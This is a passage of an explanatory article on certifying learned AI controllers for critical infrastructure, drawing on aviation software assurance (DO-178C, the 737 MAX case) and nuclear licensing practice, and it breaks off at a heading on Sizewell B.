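# Certifying AI that controls critical infrastructure: what aviation, nuclear and medical-device regulation can and cannot supply

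## What is a safety certificate, and what is a learned controller?

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or a body it has approved, that a product, an operator or an organisation meets stated requirements. A regulator must accept evidence that an aircraft is safe enough before an airline can carry passengers in it, and the same applies before a power company can run a reactor or a manufacturer can sell many kinds of medical device. These regimes were developed for machines whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. More recently, engineers have begun to build learned controllers, which are control systems, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and other infrastructure are now working out whether they can accept learned controllers, and on what evidence.

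The valve that feeds water to a steam generator in a nuclear power station is enough to explain most of the ideas involved. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, hot water from the core runs through thousands of tubes inside the steam generator, a tall vessel. Water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine. Pumps replace the steam with fresh water, called feedwater, and the valve controls the flow of feedwater. If too little arrives, the tubes are left uncovered and the reactor loses its normal way of removing heat, while too much sends droplets into the turbine, which can damage the blades. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began when the main feedwater pumps stopped.

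### Hazards and failures

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines hazards as circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, and risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. In a nuclear reactor, a low water level is a hazard and a damaged core is the harm. Where the severity is largely fixed, engineers focus on reducing the frequency.

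Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a level sensor that sticks. It produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. If nothing catches the error, a valve closes when it should open, and that departure from specified or expected behaviour is the failure. The distinction is useful because a design can tolerate faults. For example, a comparison with another sensor can expose the wrong value before the valve moves.

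Engineers express failure frequency in two units. The feedwater controller runs continuously, so they count its failures per hour of operation. A protection system, the separate equipment that shuts the reactor down when the level passes a limit, rarely has to act, so they use the probability that it fails when needed, called its failure probability per demand.

Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the controller should fail this way about once in eleven years, and each failure is a demand on the protection system. If the protection system fails on one demand in a thousand, both will fail together about once in 11,000 years. These numbers are only illustrative, and multiplying them is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a shared sensor gave both systems false readings, which engineers call a common-cause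 failure, the interval could shrink towards eleven years. For critical computer-based systems, Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target at less than one failure in a billion demands.

An accident can also start without a broken part. They classify Three Mile Island as a "system failure", which is caused by unexpected interactions between components, sometimes when every component meets its requirements.

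### Standard, certificate, licence, safety case

A standard is a published set of requirements, usually written by a committee. Following it is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. A certificate is an assessor's finding that something meets a standard or a regulation, and it covers only what the assessor examined. For example, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that an outside body, LRQA, has certified Adelard's quality-management system against ISO 9001. That certificate covers how Adelard runs its work, so it is not evidence that the report's conclusions about AI are right.

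A licence is legal permission to carry out an activity. It normally belongs to an operator, comes with conditions, and lasts only as long as the operator meets them. A company can hold certificates for every pump and valve on a nuclear site and still have no licence to run the reactor.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Bloomfield and Rushby use the broader term assurance case, because the same form of argument can also support claims about security. Unlike a certificate, which gives a verdict, a safety case sets out the reasons, so a critic can challenge a particular step. In British nuclear practice, as Adelard describes it, the argument has to show that designers have identified and dealt with the hazards, and that the remaining risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The last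 phrase means the operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the gain.

In practice, a regulator may check a safety case against standards, accept certificates for some components and then grant a licence. How much evidence it requires depends on how serious a failure could be. Aviation, for instance, grades software from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect).

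### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from harm by accident or fault, while security is protection against people who intend harm. The failure rates above concern safety, because they describe failures that happen regardless of the consequences. An attacker can wait for the worst moment, choose the false reading that does the most damage, and attack the protection system first, so the calculation that gave 11,000 years does not apply to deliberate attacks.

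A controller of infrastructure needs both safety and security because it moves physical equipment and increasingly receives its measurements and commands over networks. An empty steam generator is equally dangerous whether a sensor stuck or an intruder forged its signal. The two aims can also conflict. Adelard gives the example of a facial-recognition system at a door, which designers can bias towards refusing entry when it is unsure. Refusing entry is more secure, but it may be unsafe when a technician has to get in and close a valve by hand.

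### Controllers that engineers write and controllers that learn

A feedback controller measures something, compares it with the value it ought to have, and acts to shrink the gap. Mechanical governors did this before computers existed. A common textbook form for the feedwater valve would be

u = Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · ∫ e dt

where e is the gap between the desired and the measured water level, u is the valve opening, and Kₚ and Kᵢ are two constants. The first term reacts to the gap as it is now, and the second to a gap that has persisted. An engineer picks the two constants, can calculate how the loop will respond near normal operation, and can write the formula into a specification for a tester to check the code against.

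The water level in a steam generator is hard to control, though. When the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the pressure in the vessel drops and the bubbles in the boiling water expand, so the measured level rises even though the vessel is losing water. A controller that used only the level would cut the feedwater flow when the vessel needed more. Conventional designs also compare the steam going out with the feedwater coming in. This works, but it is fiddly to tune across the whole power range, and people propose neural networks for this sort of job.

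A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers, adds the results and an offset, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. A small network with five plant measurements as inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output contains 4,609 adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly measures how badly the network is doing and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that should improve the result. No engineer chooses any of these numbers for a reason that could go into a specification.

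In supervised learning, every example in the training data comes with the answer the network should give. For the feedwater valve, the examples could be years of plant records, each pairing the measurements at one moment with the flow that a good operator or an existing controller chose. Training adjusts the network to make the average gap between its answers and the recorded ones as small as possible, so it learns to imitate the operator or controller, including any regular mistakes in the records.

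In reinforcement learning, the network learns from a score rather than from examples of correct actions. The designer writes a reward function, which scores how well things are going, and the network tries actions, normally in a simulator, until it finds a way of acting that earns a high total over time. A feedwater reward might take off points for every centimetre the water is from the right level, and many more for an emergency shutdown. If the designer leaves out valve wear, nothing in the training discourages a controller that wears the valve out. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the control drums of very small reactors, which have to follow changing demand for power. The motive is economic, because such reactors will pay only if they cost little to operate, and autonomous control is one way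 to reduce that cost.

Both kinds of training can stop before the network goes into service or continue afterwards. A frozen model keeps the weights it had when its developers tested it. A continually learning model keeps adjusting its weights using data from operation, so it can adapt to an ageing plant, but earlier test results may no longer apply to it. Adelard judges that justifying such a model would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, and that this is infeasible in most cases. The consultancy therefore assumes frozen models through most of its analysis.

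Even when a controller's weights are frozen, sensors drift, plants change, and the surrounding software may adapt. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), for example, pairs reinforcement learning with a fast approximate model of a salt-cooled reactor, and a statistical filter keeps correcting that model from live plant data.

### What AI does in a plant

How much any of this matters depends on the job that the AI has.

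| Role | What the AI does | On the feedwater system |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Gives information or proposes an action; a person decides and acts | Warns that a pump bearing is wearing out |
| Acting under supervision | Moves equipment within set limits while an operator watches and can veto | Adjusts the target water level during a planned change of power |
| Controlling | Runs a loop continuously, too fast for anyone to approve each move | Sets the flow every second |
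| Protecting | Decides whether to bring the plant to a safe state | Shuts the reactor down when the level is too low |

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) classified AI by its autonomy and by the significance of its failures. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) builds on their scheme, with four levels of autonomy: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Adelard rates the first two as low risk, limited control as medium and full autonomy as high, but warns that even a system that only advises can be dangerous if it misleads operators during a critical decision.

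Protection systems do not fit on that ladder. A simple relay that shuts down a reactor has almost no autonomy, yet its failure could be the worst on the site. Adelard therefore uses a separate grading, based on how a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and how easily monitors or people would notice it. The highest grade goes to AI that performs safety-critical functions and whose failures are hard to detect.

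A learned model has already helped run a small reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a news release of 13 July, describes an experiment on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team linked the reactor to supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. They first adjusted its power remotely through an automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. The system calculated movements of one auxiliary control rod to smooth small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. This is a controlling role, limited to a single actuator, and the reactor's own safety systems could still override the system.

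This is thin evidence about power stations. The release gives no figures for how long the learned model was in the loop or how it compared with the ordinary one. PUR-1 is also an undemanding and unusual reactor. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), it has sixteen fuel elements, relies on natural circulation for cooling, and was the first reactor that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed to run with fully digital instrumentation and control.

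China has a much larger plan, called "AI for ADANES". The Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the road map on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. ADANES is the nuclear plant itself, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. Its core cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, so a particle accelerator drives it, and the reaction dies away when the beam stops. *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026), a China Daily article that the institute reposted on its website, describes a five-layer architecture: shared data, models of the physics, control of the physical plant, cooperating software agents and "continuous evolution".

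The planned jobs are more specific than the architecture. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, lists four in *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026): fast simulation to shorten design, control that keeps the beam stable over long periods, early warning of faults, and digital assessment of nuclear safety. The AI would advise in three of these jobs but control the beam in the other, which is consequential because the beam drives the reaction. None of the four puts AI in charge of the protection system.

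Sun and Zheng (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, give the fifth layer's fuller Chinese name as continual learning and evolution. If this means weights that change in service, it is the arrangement that Adelard thinks operators could seldom justify. The reporters also repeat the claim that the road map resolves the conflict between black-box AI and an industry with no tolerance for safety failures, but no operating record supports that yet. CiADS, the facility that is to test the system, was still under construction in July, and the institute plans demonstration and industrial use for later stages.

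### A neural network on the feedwater valve

A regulator of power stations would have to decide a case that falls between a teaching reactor and a road map. In this case, the operator of a pressurised-water power reactor wants to replace its conventional feedwater controller with the small network above. Once a second, the network reads the water level, steam flow, feedwater flow, feedwater temperature and reactor power, then sets the feedwater flow. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator and froze it before installation. Operators can switch to manual control.

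A conventional protection system with its own sensors and fixed limits runs alongside the network. If the level falls too low, this system shuts the reactor down and starts auxiliary feedwater pumps. If the level rises too high, it stops the turbine and shuts off the main feedwater. The network cannot change those limits or block the system's signals.

The consultancy Adelard calls this limited control, and gives the example of an AI that controls the flow through a pipe. A narrow output helps because an analyst can list the ways it can be wrong: too much flow, too little, or flow that fluctuates while the plant is steady. It is harder to predict when the network will make these errors, because its output can change abruptly when its inputs change slightly.

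The operator must also justify using a network. Adelard points out that if hard limits make every possible output safe, they would do the same for a random number generator. So the operator would have to show that the network improves on the conventional controller, for example by causing fewer unplanned shutdowns, each of which is a demand on the protection system.

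## How does aviation certify software that could bring down an aircraft?

A protection system backs up the feedwater network and can shut the reactor down. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a shutdown, so some of its software must keep working until landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve this software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011).

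Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a stall guard to a new airliner. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Two small vanes on the nose measure this angle. When it gets too high, the stall guard's software tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The function can fail by doing nothing in a real stall, by moving the stabiliser too far or too late, or by pushing the nose down when nothing is wrong. Rushby notes that malfunctions and unintended actions are often more serious than the loss of a function.

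### Failure classes and their targets

The manufacturer and the regulator first agree which rules apply to the aircraft and how the manufacturer will show compliance. Engineers then carry out a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they list the ways it could fail and judge what each failure would do to the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. They do this before deciding how to build the function.

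The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the main safety rule for airliner systems, sorts failures into five classes. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the software needs. The last two columns of the table below follow *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), which summarises the software standard DO-178C.

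| Failure class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Decision |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Statement |
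| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E | None | None |

If the stall guard fails to act, the pilots lose a protection but can still fly, so engineers might classify that failure as major. If it pushes the nose down hard just after take-off, the aircraft could hit the ground, which is catastrophic. The worst failure determines the level, so this software would be level A.

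The one-in-a-billion target goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, Britain's aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. The authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour.

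Fleets have grown much larger since the target was set. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a modern aircraft type makes between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, averaging about 90 minutes each. At the top of that range, a failure that exactly met the target would happen once or twice, although the FAA defines such a failure as one that nobody expects to happen at all. The agency has kept the figure because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe. It also treats the number as an aid to judgement, and will not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can occur.

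Under a second rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever the result of the calculation. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, and it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The stall guard therefore cannot rely on one vane. It must compare the readings from both vanes and stop if they disagree.

The comparison can also fail, perhaps without anyone noticing. Suppose a vane fails about once in 100,000 hours. To limit undetected vane failures to one in a billion hours, the chance that the comparison has already failed when the vane does must be no more than one in 10,000. If the comparison circuit fails once in a million hours, it needs checking at least every hundred hours. The FAA prefers the aircraft to run such checks itself and does not want manufacturers to leave them to widely spaced maintenance visits.

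A manufacturer's safety assessment may also assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if it is easy to recognise and the correct response does not overload them. The assessment uses failure rates for components, but the FAA does not ask for the probability that the crew will respond incorrectly, because it considers such estimates infeasible. Specialists instead make a yes-or-no judgement about whether the crew can handle the failure, sometimes backed by simulator tests.

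### Four documents, and what DO-178C demands

Most of this work follows four industry documents, and *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how they fit together. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, including the hazard assessment described above. Engineers use the results when they apply ARP4754B to choose the architecture, assign assurance levels and divide the requirements between software and hardware. DO-178C then applies to the software, and DO-254 to complex electronic hardware.

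SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) includes both validation, which checks that the requirements are the right ones, and verification, which checks that the design meets them. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) adds advice on putting the guidelines into practice. None of the four documents is law. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, for example, DO-178C is an acceptable way to comply, but an applicant who chooses it should meet every objective for the assigned level.

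DO-178C deals mostly with verification. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists ten tables of objectives, five of which cover checks on the requirements, the design, the code, the tests and the checking itself. Developers break each high-level requirement, such as "the stall guard shall not act when the vanes disagree", into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. They keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests, and the code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is suspect because it does something nobody asked for.

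Reviewers check each of these steps, and for some objectives they must be independent of the people who did the work. Level A has only two more objectives than level B. Most of the extra effort goes into more independent checking and a stricter form of structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise.

Testers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code they cover. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that if the tests leave some code unexercised, either a requirement is missing or the code does something that nobody specified. The three coverage measures in the table differ in strictness. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires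 the tests to show that each input to a decision can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

Suppose the stall guard should push the nose down if the vanes agree (A) and either the angle is above the limit (B) or it is rising fast (C). In logical form, the decision is A and (B or C). Three inputs have eight combinations, but four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: vanes agree | B: above the limit | C: rising fast | Push the nose down? |
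|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair.

Suppose a programmer reversed C, so that it is true when the angle is *not* rising fast. Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage, and tests 1 and 2 together give full decision coverage, but the faulty code passes both because C makes no difference in either. It fails test 3, where it pushes the nose down for no reason. The number of tests that MC/DC avoids also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC needs as few as eleven tests.

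Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests written from requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. It also exposes code that no test can reach. These benefits depend on code having branches that correspond to requirements, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that one test can give a neural network 100% coverage.

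### Who checks the evidence

Regulators do not have enough staff to examine all of this themselves. The FAA has long relied on designated engineers, whom it approves but the manufacturers employ. They follow a software project from the start and review it at set stages. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like the "fox guarding the henhouse", but argues that these engineers know their systems better than an outsider could and that there are more of them.

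Once the FAA has accepted the evidence for the whole aircraft, including the findings it delegated, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

### Is an assurance level a failure rate?

The stall guard's safety assessment assigns failure rates to the vanes and a level to the software. Level A does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Vanes wear out, and their maker can count failures across thousands of identical parts. Software does not wear out, but if it contains a fault, it fails whenever the exact circumstances that trigger the fault recur.

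The targets are failure rates, but the additional evidence at higher levels is all about correctness, so it is unclear why more of it should make failures rarer. Rushby calls this a conundrum. He favours the answer given by the reliability researchers Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, that more evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Software is perfect only if it meets its written requirements (which makes it correct) and those requirements were the right ones.

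Daniels and Tudor rely on the service record instead. They write that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. They regard this record as sufficient, given nearly 30 years of experience and about 27,000 commercial jets in service. They distrust statistical models of software failure, many of which assume that the chance of failure is the same on every run. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

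Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that testing such a program without a proper sample of dates is a textbook mistake, and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argues that the examples break the conditions for using the model. Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing before an aircraft enters service. Littlewood and Strigini's main objection is that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and an incomplete one. To complete it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems have met the target, and that they met it because their developers followed DO-178.

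The record is good evidence that the whole system works, but the critics are right that it cannot separate the effect of DO-178 from the other factors Rushby credits: experienced companies, slow and cautious changes in design, and honest investigation of accidents. As Daniels and Tudor themselves stress, the record also excludes an important group of accidents, those in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong for the situation. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software, as specified, held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight.

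### After the certificate

The regulator stays involved after approval. A manufacturer that changes a certified design must at least assess how the change affects the original safety assessment. The result can be a short statement that the old analysis still holds, or a plan for almost as much new evidence as the original approval required. For software, DO-178C requires developers to identify every version, record problems and control changes, so that the code on the aircraft is the code the reviewers saw.

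Airlines and manufacturers have to report serious faults. If a fault makes a design unsafe, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft. In extreme cases, the FAA grounds the fleet. Separate bodies, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate accidents to find causes rather than assign blame, and later standards incorporate the lessons.

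Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Because this result is about long-run safety, a regulator still has to decide whether repairing a particular fault can wait.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function much like the stall guard. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 as an amendment to the certificate it had issued for the original 737 in 1967. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, so at high angles of attack they add lift that tends to pitch the nose up. To meet the handling rules, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

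MCAS was originally designed to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to act, and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the g-force signal and allowed it to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two vanes measuring angle of attack, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

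Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic failures, so Boeing could not have relied on one vane if it had classed the activation as catastrophic.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving by itself and correct it within about four seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unwanted activations in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty vane sets off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

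By this time the FAA delegated work to a certification unit inside Boeing, whose members the company selected and managed. This work came to include the safety assessment for the stabiliser controls. An international panel that the FAA convened after the accidents concluded that Boeing's submissions had not presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training standards group about MCAS's extension to low speeds. A jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

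On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling crews how to stop a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS by name. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

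On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after it left Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as the directive required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021.

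The hazard assessment failed, as did the validation of the requirements that came out of it. Daniels and Tudor note that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, so stricter coding or testing under DO-178C would not have helped. The requirements allowed MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty vane, which looked acceptable because of an untested assumption about pilots. Boeing kept that assumption when it gave MCAS four times as much authority.

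Delegation made the mistake harder to catch, but delegation alone does not explain it. FAA engineers who received the same assessment could also have accepted it, because the agency's guidance let manufacturers rely on the crew.

The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack vanes, stops if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle gets too high. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve individual members of manufacturers' certification units. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the FAA has validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft and begun issuing them itself, but it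 let Boeing resume part of that work in September 2025.

The FAA revised its system-safety rule and the accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis*, in August 2024. As the 2020 Act instructed, the guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. But the safety assessment may still assume that pilots will respond correctly if specialists judge that the failure is recognisable and the workload reasonable.

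## How are nuclear control and protection systems licensed?

Unlike an airliner in flight, a reactor can usually stop within seconds, when control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction. But radioactive decay in the fuel continues to give off heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the plant needs cooling for a long time afterwards. Nuclear regulators therefore focus mainly on the equipment that shuts the reactor down, cools it and keeps radioactive material inside. They also ask what would happen if that equipment failed.

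### Layers of defence

Defence in depth means putting several safeguards one behind another, so that the public comes to harm only if all of them fail. Some are physical barriers, such as the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment building. Others are systems or people that have to act. In the power station with a neural network on its feedwater valve, the network is the first layer and the protection system is the second. If both fail, operators can still shut the reactor down and start the auxiliary pumps by hand.

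The layers give little protection if one fault can disable several of them. One of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) General Design Criteria, which date from 1971, limits the connections between control and protection systems so that safety is "not significantly impaired". Another requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control the chain reaction, such as the accidental withdrawal of control rods. The designer therefore has to assume that the controller will sometimes do the wrong thing, whatever the reason.

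Regulators also grade equipment by how much safety depends on it. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for staff who review digital equipment, has three categories. The system that shuts down the reactor belongs in the highest. A chiller that keeps the control room cool belongs in the middle category, because operators have other ways to manage the temperature and can shut the plant down if they must. The feedwater network would probably also fall in the middle category, because its failure could start an accident even though it isn't protection equipment. British practice and the international standards make similar distinctions, with functions in categories A to C and systems in classes 1 to 3.

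Equipment can move into a higher category because of how it is connected. If a shutdown signal can reach a valve only through the equipment that normally controls that valve, NRC reviewers expect everything on the signal's path to be in the highest category. For example, if the protection system's command to close the feedwater valve had to pass through the computer that runs the network, that computer would need the same quality of evidence as the protection system. Designers can avoid this by giving the protection system its own valve.

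### Four channels with the same fault

Protection systems are redundant, meaning they have more equipment than the job requires. A common design has four channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and shuts the reactor down when any two signal a shutdown. One broken channel can neither cause a false shutdown nor prevent a real one. The system fails to act only if at least three channels fail together.

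Suppose each channel fails on one demand in a hundred, independently of the others. With p = 0.01, the probability that at least three of the four fail is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

or about four in a million. Now suppose that one in every hundred channel failures has a cause that affects all four. The probability of a common-cause failure is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is about 25 times higher than the first figure. Adding a fifth channel would hardly help.

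Software makes redundant channels more likely to fail together. Four relays rarely wear out on the same day, but four copies of a program contain the same faults, and similar readings will trigger them at about the same time. The NRC acknowledges in its guidance that, apart from a few fairly simple designs, nobody can fully test digital systems or know all the ways they can fail. A shared fault can stop the system from acting when it should, or make it act when nothing is wrong.

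Independence between channels, through separate power supplies and limits on communication, stops a fault in one channel from spreading to the others. It doesn't protect against a fault that was in every channel from the start, so designers also use diversity, meaning equipment that works differently and is unlikely to contain the same fault.

The NRC has applicants assume that a shared software fault has occurred, rather than estimate how often one will, which traditional design analysis cannot predict. Applicants then go through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis one by one and identify what else would protect the plant. They may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones in the ordinary analysis. If nothing else would work, they normally have to add a diverse backup. The backup can perform a different function from the system it backs up, and it can be ordinary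 industrial equipment of sufficient quality, or even an operator with enough time to act.

The Commission relaxed this policy in May 2023. Applicants can now use risk calculations to argue that a particular common-cause failure poses too little risk to need a diverse backup. They must still provide independent displays and manual controls in the main control room, or show that another arrangement is as safe.

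How much diversity helps is uncertain. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports the conclusions of a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety authorities. The group thought diverse software could be useful, but called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they assumed complete independence between two programs. It also found that mistakes in the requirements usually have the most serious effects. Two teams that program separately from the same mistaken requirement will both produce faulty software.

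### The main standards

The international standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the American ones from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEC 61513 | All the instrumentation and control systems that matter to safety: how to divide functions among them, set their requirements and manage them from design to modification |
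| IEC 60880 | Software for the most important safety functions (category A): how to specify, write, check and change it |
| IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Computers and other programmable devices in safety systems; it supplements IEEE 603, the general US standard for those systems |

As with DO-178C in aviation, much of what these standards require is evidence of a disciplined process. The 1998 study group judged that following the standards of the time could not by itself show that a system was fit for purpose.

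### Rules in America, arguments in Britain

An applicant in the United States must satisfy the NRC's regulations. Some set broad aims, while others are specific, including one that requires compliance with IEEE 603 or its predecessor. The NRC also publishes guides and review plans that describe methods it accepts. These are not binding, but an applicant that departs from the review plan must list the differences and show that its own method also satisfies the regulations, so most applicants have good reason to stay close to the guides. The NRC also offers an optional route that relies more on performance targets, under its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

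In Britain, the law sets operators the goal of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable, and each operator writes its own safety case to show that it has done so. The operator also needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and most of the licence's conditions require it to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety. ONR inspectors judge the safety case with the help of the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, which are guidance for inspectors, not rules for operators.

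These principles include nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level and a stricter Basic Safety Objective. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a new plant should at least meet the Level. Once it reaches the Objective, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, though the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable. In practice, an operator at the Level can reject a safety measure only if it costs at least ten times as much as the benefit is worth. At the Objective, the factor falls to one.

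The British approach gives designers more freedom to propose something unusual but less certainty about what the regulator will accept. American designers can look up an accepted method, unless the equipment is too new for any guide to cover it.

### Sizewell B

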